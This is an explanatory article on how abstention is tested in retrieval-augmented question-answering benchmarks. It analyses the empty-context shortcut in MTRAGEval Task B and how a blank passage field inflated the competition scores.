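# Empty-context shortcuts in question-answering benchmarks that measure abstention

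## How benchmarks test whether a model abstains

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers that researchers use to compare language models. In many benchmarks, each question comes with some text, and the model has to answer from that text alone. Some questions can't be answered from the text, and the right response to those is to decline, for example with "I don't know" or "the documents do not say". Researchers call this abstention. A model's abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains.

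Abstention rates are easy to inflate by accident. If the unanswerable questions are the only ones that come without text, a program can get them all right by checking whether a field is blank. Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026), in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, call this the empty-context shortcut. They found it in Task B of MTRAGEval, a 2026 competition they won, where all 97 unanswerable questions came without passages.

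### What a test item contains

Most of these benchmarks imitate retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches passages from a document collection and a language model answers from them. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). The system in that paper split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks, fetched the few that best matched a question, and passed them to a text generator along with the question. The paper distinguishes parametric memory, which is whatever the model absorbed in training and holds in its numerical weights, from non-parametric memory, which is the searchable index that people can inspect and replace without retraining the model. The design matters for abstention because the search returns the top-ranked passages even when the best of them is a poor match, so a plain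 RAG system of this kind never gives its model an empty context.

In *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark from which MTRAGEval grew, the model receives a question, the earlier turns of the conversation, some passages and an instruction. The instruction is to write fewer than 150 words grounded in the passages, and to say "I do not have specific information" if they don't contain the answer. To test the language model separately from the search, *MTRAG* supplies reference passages, which human annotators marked as relevant to the question.

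Whether an item is answerable depends on both the question and the text. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. This definition can be applied without knowing the true answer. In the paper's example, the question is which country Ali lives in. The context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

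### Answers from memory

A benchmark might pair the question "In what year did the Sydney Opera House open?" with a passage stating that Queen Elizabeth II opened it on 20 October 1973. If the passage is removed, the benchmark counts the question as unanswerable, but a language model may well still give the correct answer, "1973".

For as long as RAG has existed, systems have answered some questions correctly even when the retrieved documents lacked the answer. Lewis and colleagues reported that their system correctly answered 11.8% of Natural Questions items (a set of real search queries) when no retrieved document contained the answer. A system that could only copy answers from documents would have scored zero. Joren and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 correctly answered 35–62% of items with insufficient context. Memory cannot fully explain this, since models still answered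 many questions correctly after the researchers removed those the models could answer without documents. Partial clues in the text presumably help too.

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tests how much memory leads a model to answer when it should decline. It uses 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics and ten copies of each, with invented names, dates and numbers in place of the real ones. Some of the questions ask for information that the document lacks. If memory leads models to answer these, they should decline more often on the fictitious copies, where memory is of little use. On the questions that call for reasoning, OLMo-3 7B Instruct did decline more often on the fictitious copies, by 4.2 percentage points. OLMo-3 7B Think declined less often, by 5.5 points, and GPT-OSS-20B showed no significant change. Memory therefore affects some models, but it is a weaker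 and less uniform explanation than one might expect.

Researchers also disagree about whether "1973" deserves a penalty. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) holds that when the context is missing or irrelevant, an ideal system should answer correctly from memory if it knows the answer. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists the same behaviour as a failure, "correct but unsupported", because users cannot check the answer against the sources and get no warning when the memory is wrong. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) takes a position that seems sensible, that recall from memory is a problem only when the instructions say to answer only from the documents. An abstention benchmark with such an instruction can fairly mark "1973" as wrong, but its score then measures whether the model keeps to the documents rather than whether it knows the limits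 of its own knowledge.

Benchmarks also need a rule for what counts as abstention. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, define abstention as the refusal to answer a query, but treat it as a spectrum that includes partial abstention, such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". Benchmarks usually identify abstentions with an automatic classifier, often another language model, which Katsis and colleagues call an IDK ("I don't know") judge. These classifiers follow different rules, so two benchmarks can report different abstention rates for identical responses. The one in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) counts expressions of high uncertainty as abstention, so "I'm not sure, perhaps 1973" would probably qualify. The one in *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) does not count a response as abstention if it attempts to guess from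 the context or from the model's own knowledge.

### Five ways to make an unanswerable item

A benchmark needs a supply of questions whose answers the model will not find. The Opera House question can yield five of them.

| Method | Question | Passages the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the passages out | In what year did the Sydney Opera House open? | None |
| Pair the question with random text | The same | A paragraph on the life cycle of salmon |
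| Supply retrieved near misses | The same | "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932." |
| Delete the supporting passage | The same | The item's other passages, on the architect and the roof tiles |
| Write a new question about a real passage | In what year did Jørn Utzon win the design competition for the Opera House? | "Queen Elizabeth II opened the Sydney Opera House on 20 October 1973." |

Katsis and colleagues give the model no passages on unanswerable questions. This simulates a perfect retriever, which would return nothing when the collection contains no answer. But no real retriever is perfect, and a system that always fetches the top five passages will fetch five that don't answer the question.

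In the other four methods, the model receives distractor passages (distractors), which come with a question but do not contain its answer. Random text is the easiest kind to produce. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* replaces a question's context with one from another question and repeats this five times. There is a small chance that the random text is relevant, but nobody needs to check it by hand.

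Near misses are harder to produce and to dismiss. The Harbour Bridge sentence, for example, has the right city, the right verb and a year. A hard negative is a passage that a search system ranks highly because it resembles the question, but that lacks the answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, made unanswerable items by dropping the passages that hold the answer and filling all five slots with hard negatives. An automatic check rejected any candidate that contained a known form of the answer. Because the check only compares strings, it could miss a passage that gives the answer in unexpected words, leaving an answerable item labelled unanswerable.

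Deleting the supporting passage may leave behind other text on the question's subject, or a second passage that states the same fact. To avoid leaving such a duplicate, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) removes the supporting passage along with its whole topic family. It then refills the context with ten passages, either random or retrieved. Deletion and replacement are often combined in this way.

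The last method, used in the well-known reading test SQuAD 2.0, keeps the passage and changes the question. According to *SAGE-QA* (2026), SQuAD 2.0 added unanswerable questions to penalise models that match keywords or guess. A model that scans the Opera House passage for a year will find 1973 and give it as the year of the competition, which Utzon won in 1957.

Setiawan also includes a condition that edits a passage containing the correct answer so that it supports a wrong one, such as 1968 instead of 1973. The edited passage counts as sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition because it gives a plausible answer. To abstain on such an item, a model must suspect that the passage is false, which is a different skill from noticing that the answer is missing.

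### When an empty field gives the answer away

In machine learning, a shortcut is roughly a feature of the input that predicts the right label without the skill under test. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned the positions rather than the shapes. The original test could not have revealed this, since position predicted shape in every picture.

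Abstention benchmarks are meant to test whether a model can read the passages and detect that they lack the answer. The empty-context shortcut is the rule "abstain if and only if no passages are given". This rule makes the right abstention decision on every item when all the unanswerable items come without passages and all the answerable ones come with them.

In a hypothetical test of ten items, six are answerable and have one reference passage each, and four are unanswerable and have an empty passage field. The test scores only the decision to answer or abstain, not the quality of the answers. A rule that abstains whenever the passage field is empty would abstain on the four unanswerable items and attempt the other six. It would score ten out of ten on answerability, with an abstention rate of 100% on the unanswerable items.

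Adding one distractor to each of the four empty fields gives all ten items exactly one passage, so the rule never abstains. It gets the six answerable items right and the four unanswerable ones wrong. Its score falls to 60%, which is what a program that always answers would get.

The general case is easy to write down. Let a test have *A* answerable and *U* unanswerable items, let *a* be the fraction of answerable items that are empty, and let *u* be the fraction of unanswerable items that are empty. The rule's accuracy on answerability is

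$$\frac{A(1-a) + U\,u}{A + U}$$

This reaches 100% only when *a* = 0 and *u* = 1. If two of the four unanswerable items in the example had a distractor and two stayed empty, the rule would score 80%, still gaining 20 points without reading anything. The rule abstains on a share *u* of the unanswerable items, so any benchmark that leaves some of them empty lets it get that share right.

Adding one distractor per item defeats only this rule. If the distractor is the paragraph about salmon, a program could still separate the two groups by counting the words shared by question and passage. It could also separate them by counting passages if the answerable items had three each and the unanswerable ones had one. Checking for such leaks is part of a benchmark audit, but the example already suggests that a good distractor must make the unanswerable items look like the answerable ones, except that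 they lack the answer.

### A rule in the system and a model left to itself

Empty items are trivially easy for a system whose builder has noticed them. A system here means everything between the test item and the final response, including any ordinary code around the language model. Bondarenko and colleagues added a step that replaced the output with "I don't have an answer" whenever the passage field was empty. Their entry got the maximum score of 1.00 on those items, with no contribution from its language models.

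Without such a rule, a language model may still answer when the passages are missing, because it may be able to answer the question without them. Bondarenko and colleagues also ran three of the models they tested on the same empty items without the rule. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained on 79.4% of them, Meno-Lite-0.1 (a 7-billion-parameter model of their own) on 54%, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 23.7%. The prompts for all three included a worked example in which there were no documents and the reply declined to answer. None of these is a current frontier model, and newer ones may do better, but the wide spread shows that an empty context does not guarantee that a model will abstain.

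*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) attributes answering without evidence to how models are trained. If a model that answers from retrieved documents sees only training examples with answers, training never penalises it for answering without support, however accurate it becomes on supported questions. The paper proposes training on matched versions of each question, with and without supporting evidence. A model trained this way learned to abstain when the search missed the evidence, but judging whether partly relevant evidence is enough remained an open problem.

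Some models instead tend to decline when given no passages. Setiawan also tested three small models without passages, leaving them to rely on memory, and one of them, Phi-4-mini, declined 95% of the questions from HotpotQA, a set whose questions require combining several facts. With five hard negatives in the prompt and no instruction about abstaining, the same model answered 26.7% of the Natural Questions items that it should have declined. The two figures are not directly comparable because the questions and prompts differ, but they suggest that one should not infer how a model handles irrelevant passages from how it behaves without any passages.

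A question with no documents can test whether a bare model abstains rather than answering from memory, but not how well it reads. Leaderboards rank whole systems, and a system can abstain by checking for an empty context field, so a leaderboard score doesn't show even whether the model itself would abstain. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct alone would abstain on 23.7% of MTRAGEval's unanswerable questions, while the same model with such a check would abstain on all of them.

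## MTRAGEval Task B: every unanswerable question had no passages

The empty fields in MTRAGEval come from how IBM's annotators made the questions. For *MTRAG*, which later served as the competition's training data, each annotator chatted with a live RAG system. The annotator wrote a question, and the system fetched passages and drafted a reply. The annotator then removed irrelevant passages, searched for better ones and repaired the reply. Katsis and colleagues report repairs on 92% of the turns. The annotators produced 110 conversations over four document collections: Wikipedia pages, a finance forum, US government websites and a cloud provider's technical documentation. These conversations yield 842 items, each consisting of a question and the conversation before it.

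Annotators also labelled each question by whether the collection could answer it. Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026), who built the follow-up benchmark *MTRAG-UN* by the same process, call a question unanswerable when the annotator could find no relevant passages. They asked annotators for at least two such questions per conversation. Reference passages are the ones an annotator marked as relevant, so an unanswerable question has none, and its passage field stays blank unless the designers put something else there. Katsis and colleagues left it blank to simulate a perfect retriever.

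*AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Athanasiou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a training question in which a user asks, "Where do the Cardinals play this week?" The collection holds only the team's 2017 schedule. A real search would probably return that schedule, and the model would have to notice that it is years out of date. When given only reference passages, the model receives the conversation and the question but no schedule, so it doesn't have to notice this.

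### Withheld labels and a visible blank

MTRAGEval was Task 8 of SemEval-2026, part of an annual series of language-processing competitions. *MTRAGEval*, the proposal by Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, divides the task into three parts. In Task A, systems find the relevant passages. In Task B, they receive the reference passages and write a reply. In Task C, they do both. The proposal describes Task B as answering from "a set of relevant passages", but unanswerable questions have no relevant passages.

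The organisers took some care to prevent leaks. They used only one question from each test conversation, because a later question would come with the reply to an earlier one. They also ran Task B after Tasks A and C, which matters because the reference passages in Task B are the answers to Task A. ACL's *Call for Participation* listed tentative dates of 10–20 January 2026 for Tasks A and C and 21–31 January for Task B. On the competition's web page, IBM's *MTRAGEval*, they told entrants that the test data would name the document collection but leave out the answerability label.

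The blank field still revealed that label. Entrants had learned from the training data that a blank meant either an unanswerable question or one of ten conversational turns such as "Thank you". The test set had no conversational turns, so a blank there always meant an unanswerable question. Bondarenko and colleagues had clearly seen the pattern, because when they chose worked examples for their prompts, they sorted the training items into three groups, one of which was "empty context".

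The test set has 507 items:

| Label | Items | Passages supplied | Counted in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 285 | Yes | Yes |
| Unanswerable | 97 | No | Yes |
| Underspecified | 78 | Yes | No |
| Partially answerable | 47 | Yes | Yes |

An underspecified question is too vague to have one answer. In one test item, the user asks whether there is a daily limit "to hunt the animal in California", and the right response is to ask which animal. Bondarenko and colleagues report that the organisers left the 78 underspecified items out of the leaderboard, so the ranking covers only the other 429, of which 22.6% are unanswerable.

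That share is much higher than in the training data, where Athanasiou and colleagues put it at 6.5%. The increase follows from the organisers' stated aim of testing what models had found hard in *MTRAG*, including answerability. As a result, the empty-context shortcut could add about 0.23 to a team's score on the test set, while a team that tested it on the training data would have seen a gain of at most about 0.07.

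### How the ranking rewards abstention

Three metrics score each response from 0 to 1. Two of them compare the response with a reference answer that an annotator has checked and, if necessary, corrected.

The first metric is an algorithmic score that combines measures of how much of the reference answer's meaning the response covers, how closely the response matches the passages, and how many word sequences it shares with the reference answer. The second is a judge score, the median verdict of several language models that assess the response against the reference answer and the passages. The third is a faithfulness score, for which a language model checks whether the passages support the claims in the response, without using a reference answer.

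None of these metrics suits an abstention. The sentence "I do not have specific information" has few words in common with any passage, and it makes no claim for a passage to support. So an IDK judge first decides whether the response contains a full answer, a partial answer or none. Katsis and colleagues put this judge's accuracy at over 97%. Its verdict, together with the hidden label, then determines whether the metric's own value stands. The outcome is a conditioned score:

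| Item | Response gives a full or partial answer | Response abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable or partially answerable | The metric's own value | 0 |
| Unanswerable | 0 | 1 |

The organisers rank teams by averaging each conditioned metric over the items and taking the harmonic mean of the three averages. A harmonic mean stays close to its lowest input, so a system cannot easily make up for one poor metric with two good ones. The University of Amsterdam's entry (Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues, 2026, *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*) averaged 0.37, 0.68 and 0.60 on the three metrics. The ordinary mean of these averages is 0.55, but the entry's official score, their harmonic mean, is 0.51.

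Under this scheme, a system that always abstains scores only about 0.23 (97/429) on every metric and overall, because it earns 1 on the 97 unanswerable items and 0 on the other 332. A system that abstains only when the passage field is empty also earns 1 on each of the 97, but loses no points on the others by abstaining.

No other policy can beat abstaining exactly when there are no passages. Every scored item with passages was at least partly answerable, so a system that abstained on one got 0 for that item. A system that read the passages and sometimes abstained because it judged them inadequate could only lose points by doing so.

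The scheme also scores a correct abstention higher than a good answer. On answerable items, the replies that the winning system used from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview averaged 0.57 on the algorithmic score, largely because even a correct answer rarely matches the annotator's wording. The system's abstentions scored 1.00. The team's figures imply that the 97 empty items supplied about 35% of the winner's points on that metric, though they made up less than a quarter of the items.

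### Seven language models and one fixed sentence

Bondarenko and colleagues at Novosibirsk State University came first of 26 teams with a score of 0.7827. The organisers' best baseline, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.6390.

The winning system gives each item to seven language models. Four get a detailed system prompt that tells them to rely strictly on the documents, and the other three get a simpler prompt with four worked examples. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rates each reply from 0 to 1 on whether the passages support its claims, and the system submits the reply with the highest rating.

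The team had learned during development how much abstention affected the score. A system prompt that Gemini wrote based on 30 training items raised the score on a 96-item validation set from 0.721 to 0.757. The team then had Gemini criticise and revise the prompt. The revised version encouraged models to give "the most helpful answer possible" and to share partial information instead of declining, and the score fell to 0.648. The team attributes the drop mainly to models no longer abstaining when they should.

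On empty items, none of this machinery matters, because the system submits its fixed sentence regardless.

The team's breakdown of its official results covers 424 of the 429 scored items. The submitted reply came from Gemini on 285 of them, the fixed sentence on 97, Claude 4.5 Haiku on 28, the open-weight model GLM-4.6 on 12 and the team's own Meno-Lite-0.1 on two. By the team's calculation, Gemini contributed 0.48 of the total score of 0.78, the fixed sentence 0.23 and the other three models together about 0.06.

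Bondarenko and colleagues disclose all of this. They call the empty fields the most consequential flaw they found in the benchmark and recommend adding distractor passages to unanswerable questions in future. It would be unfair to call their rule cheating, because a system that receives no documents and is instructed to answer only from documents should decline, and checking for an empty field is the most reliable way to ensure that it does.

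### What the rule was worth

The value of the rule depends on how often a system would have abstained without it. Let *u* now stand for the share of scored items that are unanswerable (in the earlier formula for accuracy it meant something else). Let *r* be the system's abstention rate on those items, and *q* its average conditioned score on all the others. An abstention on an unanswerable item earns 1 and an answer earns 0, so the average of any one metric is

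$$M = (1-u)\,q + u\,r$$

The rule raises *r* to 1. It leaves *q* alone, because none of the other items is empty. The average becomes (1 − *u*)*q* + *u*, and the gain is the difference between the two:

$$M_{\text{rule}} - M = u(1-r)$$

All three metrics rise by this amount. Their harmonic mean rises by the same amount, or by slightly more when the three averages are unequal.

With *u* = 97/429, the rule adds about 0.05 per metric for a system that would otherwise have abstained on 79.4% of the empty items, as Claude 4.5 Haiku did when the team ran it without the rule. It adds about 0.10 at Meno-Lite's abstention rate of 54% and about 0.17 at the 23.7% rate of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open-weight model from Alibaba. Systems that would abstain equally often on these items gain equally, regardless of how well they answer questions.

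The same reasoning gives an estimate of the winner's score without the rule. The figures below are calculations from the team's breakdown, not published results. The calculations hold the replies to the 327 non-empty items fixed and change only the abstention rate on the 97 empty ones.

| Abstention rate on the 97 empty items | Algorithmic score | Judge score | Faithfulness score | Harmonic mean |
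|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the rule) | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 79.4% (as Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 54% (as Meno-Lite-0.1) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 23.7% (as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 0% | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

The first row is slightly above the official score of 0.7827 because the inputs are rounded and five items are missing, so differences of less than 0.01 aren't meaningful. At Haiku's abstention rate, the system would have lost first place, since the runner-up scored 0.7698. At Qwen2.5-32B's rate, it would have finished below the 0.6390 baseline. It would match that baseline at an abstention rate of roughly 36%.

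It is hard to know how often the ensemble of seven models and a judge would have abstained. Bondarenko and colleagues point out that a varied set of models would still help without the rule, since some abstain much more reliably than others. The judge checks whether the passages support a reply's claims. When there are no passages, a reply that makes no claims would presumably be rated best, and only one of the seven models would need to abstain to produce such a reply. The ensemble could therefore well have done better than Haiku alone, and 0.74 may be too pessimistic an estimate.

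### Whether the shortcut decided the ranking

Bondarenko and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they won by exploiting the empty fields, and reply that their results on the answerable items "directly refute" it. The rule never applies to those 285 items, on which the ensemble scored 0.785 and the best single model they tested, GLM-4.6 with worked examples, scored 0.782.

This is a weak defence. The margin is 0.003, which could easily be noise. More importantly, the comparison is between the ensemble and one of its own members, so it doesn't explain why this system finished ahead of 25 other teams and the baselines, which is what the complaint is about. It does suggest that running seven models gains very little over running the best one. The judge does seem to help, since picking among the seven replies at random would have scored 0.760.

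The runner-up, from Athanasiou and colleagues at the National Technical University of Athens, is better evidence for the defence. Their system is quite different. It extracts supporting sentences from the passages, drafts two answers from them and has other models choose between the two. But it handles empty items the same way. If there are no passages, it classes the question as unanswerable, and GPT-4o-mini writes a refusal of under 25 words.

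This system also treats questions with passages as answerable. When passages are present and both drafts are refusals, it requests a third draft with a prompt that forbids refusing. It also deletes phrases such as "I don't know" and "It is unclear" from the final text. Its decision to abstain therefore depends almost entirely on whether the passage field is empty. That design was right for Task B, but it would be dangerous in a system whose passages might be irrelevant.

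Both of the top teams used the rule, so it cannot explain the gap between them. If both got full marks on the 97 items with no passages, the winner scored about 0.71 on the remaining items and the runner-up about 0.69. Bondarenko and colleagues therefore seem to have beaten the runner-up on the quality of their answers.

Lower-ranked systems were probably different. Lupart and colleagues came second of 38 teams in retrieval (Task A) but 23rd of 26 in generation (Task B). They attributed their low rank in generation mainly to their system not explicitly modeling unanswerable questions. They prompted GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to answer the last question from the documents in at most 256 tokens, and did not mention declining.

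They give no abstention rate for the 97 empty items, but the formula limits how much score they could have lost on them. The rule would have raised their system's score from 0.51 to about 0.75 if the system never abstained on those items, or to about 0.63 if it abstained on half of them. Checking for a blank field accounts for nearly all of the gap between first place and 23rd in the first case, and almost half of it in the second.

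The same uncertainty applies to the winner's lead of 0.14 over the best baseline. The rule alone could account for that lead only if gpt-oss-120b abstained on no more than about 36% of the empty items. It probably abstained more often, since *MTRAG-UN* reports that OpenAI's two gpt-oss models frequently said they didn't know when a question was unanswerable. If it abstained on 70%, for example, the rule would still account for 0.07, or about half the lead.

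### Single models with and without the rule

The shortcut also seems to have distorted the winning team's comparison of its own models. Bondarenko and colleagues report overall scores on the full test set for all seven models, with GLM-4.6 first at 0.75 and Qwen2.5-32B and Meno-Lite far behind at 0.61 and 0.59. They say that in most of their evaluations they generated no replies for empty items, and they give abstention rates on those items only for Haiku, Qwen2.5-32B and Meno-Lite. It is unclear how the other four models were scored on the 97 items they were not given.

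As a check, the team's category scores for each model can be averaged, weighted by the number of items. The result should be slightly below the model's reported overall score, because a harmonic mean of averages is never lower than the average of the harmonic means. The table compares the reported scores with two such estimates over all 507 items. One gives the model full marks on the empty items, and the other uses the model's own abstention rate. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the seventh model, is missing because the team gives no score for it on partially answerable questions.

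| Model | Reported overall | Estimate with the rule | Estimate with own abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.75 | 0.74 | Not run |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 0.74 | 0.73 | Not run |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.76 | Not run |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Meno-Lite-0.1 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

GLM-4.6 and Gemini fit the estimate with the rule. Haiku, Qwen2.5-32B and Meno-Lite fit the estimate without it, each to within about 0.01. So the first two were probably credited with perfect abstention on questions they were never given, while the other three were scored on their own responses. Qwen3-235B's reported score is too low for full credit, and the team doesn't explain why. This is all inferred from rounded figures, but it is hard to find another explanation that fits five of the six models so closely.

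If it is right, much of the ranking of single models is an artefact. With the rule applied to every model, Qwen2.5-32B (0.61) and Haiku (0.71) would both rise to about 0.75, level with GLM-4.6. This agrees with the answerable items, on which the three models score almost the same (0.78). Meno-Lite would reach only about 0.67, as expected of a model with 7 billion parameters.

The correction also explains a conflict in the team's prompt results. The four models with the detailed system prompt averaged 0.73, and the three with worked examples averaged 0.63. But when the team tried both prompts on the same model, worked examples did better, by 0.4 points out of 100 for GLM-4.6 on answerable items and by 2.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The three models with worked examples are the same three that seem to have been run without the rule, and with it they would also average about 0.73.

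A second mismatch affects the ensemble's lead over GLM-4.6, which the team reports as 0.783 to 0.748. The single-model scores are consistent with an average over all 507 items, including the 78 underspecified ones, on which GLM-4.6 scored only 0.33. The ensemble's scores are consistent only with an average over the 429 items that counted in the ranking. On those 429, GLM-4.6 with the rule would score about 0.82 by the team's own judge, compared with 0.819 for the ensemble. These figures therefore give little support to the claim that seven models clearly beat the best one, and the tiny margin on answerable items is probably a more accurate measure of the ensemble's advantage.

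### The case for leaving the field empty

The organisers had some good reasons for the design. Task B was meant to test the language model separately from retrieval. If a model fails on a question that came with the wrong passages, either the passages or the model could be at fault. When there are no passages, a model that answers has drawn on its memory or made something up, so the fault is the model's.

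For models run without code to catch empty contexts, questions with no passages did measure a real difference in ability, and they showed progress over time. Katsis and colleagues ran nine language models on *MTRAG* this way, with a fixed prompt, and performance dropped dramatically on unanswerable questions. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 did comparatively well, but only because they said "I don't know" too often in general. A year later, Rosenthal and colleagues ran a newer set of models on *MTRAG-UN* and found that DeepSeek-V3 and the gpt-oss models did much better.

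Leaving the passage field empty also prevents one kind of labelling error. In these benchmarks, "unanswerable" means that an annotator searched and found nothing, and annotators miss things. Bondarenko and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that evidence for a broad question, such as how to open a small business, may be scattered over many documents or worded unexpectedly. If the organisers had filled the empty fields with search results, some passages might have contained an answer that the annotator overlooked, and systems would have lost points for finding it.

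Better unanswerable questions are also hard to obtain. Katsis and colleagues tried to generate them automatically for a synthetic companion to *MTRAG* and had little success, because the model kept writing questions that the documents could at least partly answer.

These points justify using empty items to test bare models, but not giving them more than a fifth of the weight in a competition between systems. The organisers' proposal encouraged "creative submissions", including prompt engineering and systems that query repeatedly, and nothing in the format prevented a team from checking whether the passages were missing. IBM cautioned on the competition's page that rank is not the only sign of a strong system, but that warning concerned close scores. Two systems 0.2 apart might also differ mainly in a one-line check for missing passages.

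The organisers could also cite Task C, where systems had to retrieve their own passages and there was no empty passage field to identify the questions that were unanswerable from the collection.

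## The same conversations with retrieved passages

In Task C, unanswerable questions came with whatever passages a system's search had found. Katsis and colleagues did the same in two of the three settings in which they tested nine language models on MTRAG. Those tests are close to an experiment on the empty field, because the passages change while the conversations, questions and answerability labels stay the same.

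### Three ways to supply the passages

In the reference setting, the model receives only the reference passages, as in Task B. In the second, the researchers add search results to the reference passages until there are five passages in total. In the third, the model receives the top five search results, whether or not they include the reference passages. For the searches, a language model first rewrites the user's last question so that it makes sense on its own, and Elser, a retrieval model from Elastic, then retrieves the passages.

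| Setting | Question with two reference passages | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Both reference passages | Nothing |
| Reference plus retrieved | Both reference passages and three search results | Five search results |
| Retrieved only | Five search results, which may miss both reference passages | The same five search results |

For an unanswerable question, the second and third settings give the model the same input. The empty-context shortcut therefore works only in the first setting. Apart from random variation in the replies, any difference in score between the second and third settings must come from the answerable and partially answerable questions.

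The search results are hard negatives, and probably quite reliable ones. The annotators' chat application also used Elser, so these passages should resemble those a person has already rejected, which lowers the risk that one of them contains the answer.

### Answerability accuracy

Katsis and colleagues compare the settings on the 426 items with at most two reference passages, so that there is always room for retrieved ones. They report answerability accuracy, the share of items on which the model correctly decides whether to answer or abstain. Their appendix also gives scores on the unanswerable items alone, but only for the reference setting. On these items, the average conditioned score equals the abstention rate. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

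| Model | Accuracy, reference | Accuracy, reference plus retrieved | Accuracy, retrieved only | Abstention rate, reference | Other questions refused, reference (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 34% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 20% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 44% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 33% | 23% |
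| Command R+ | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 13% | 3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 7% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 11% | 1% |

With retrieved passages, GPT-4o scores three points lower and Llama 3.1 8B scores four points higher. But only 55 of the 426 items are unanswerable, so a program that always answers would score 0.87, which matches or beats most of these models. Mixtral never abstained on an unanswerable question and still scored 0.86. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on more unanswerable questions than any other model but scored 0.78, because it also refused many questions that it could have answered from the passages.

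Let *r* be the abstention rate on the 55 unanswerable items and *s* the share of the other 371 that the model attempts. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{371\,s + 55\,r}{426}$$

In the reference setting, the appendix gives *r*, so *s* can be calculated. In the other two settings, both are unknown. GPT-4o's score of 0.86 could mean that it abstained on none of the 55 and answered about 99% of the rest, or that it abstained on all 55 and refused about 16% of the rest. Its score fell from 0.89, a difference of about 13 items. The retrieved passages may have eliminated all 11 of its correct abstentions or made it refuse more answerable questions.

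For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain amounts to about 17 items. The model had refused roughly 87 questions for which it had the reference passages, and a longer context may simply have made it readier to answer. If so, it probably answered more of the unanswerable questions too. Even if its abstention rate on those fell to zero, answering 35 more answerable questions correctly would produce the reported gain.

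### What the models had to read

Katsis and colleagues write that models struggle to say they don't know "when the answer is not included in the input passages". This is literally true when there are no passages, but most readers would take it to mean that the models read some text and failed to notice that the answer was missing. The result comes from the reference setting, where the prompt began "Given one or more documents" but supplied only the conversation. GPT-4o still answered 80% of these questions, presumably from memory or from earlier turns, which is a failure to follow the instruction rather than a failure of reading.

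The "dramatic drop" that Athanasiou and colleagues report on unanswerable questions also compares two different quantities. GPT-4o's algorithmic score is 0.48 on answerable questions, where it measures answer quality, and 0.20 on unanswerable ones, where it measures the abstention rate. They describe this as a 58% decrease. By the same comparison, Llama 3.1 70B's score hardly drops (0.45 to 0.44). Even the annotators' corrected replies score 0.87 on the unanswerable questions, which means the IDK judge did not count about seven of the 55 as abstentions.

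The "stark improvement" that Rosenthal and colleagues report for DeepSeek-V3 and the gpt-oss models on *MTRAG-UN* also comes from the reference setting, so the same caution applies. The result shows that some newer models readily decline when they receive no documents, but not whether they would notice that five plausible documents lack the answer.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain because the questions are different and the new prompt adds an instruction to ask for clarification when a question is vague. The IDK judge is now gpt-oss-120b, one of the models that did well. Frequent abstention could also mean that a model refuses too much in general, as the smaller Llama models did, but this seems unlikely for gpt-oss-120b, which had the best overall results.

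Rosenthal and colleagues ran their models with five retrieved passages but report only scores pooled over all question types. The judge score of gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.76 with reference passages to 0.65 with retrieved ones, the largest fall among the 13 models. The model may have abstained less once it had something to read, or the search may have missed passages it needed.

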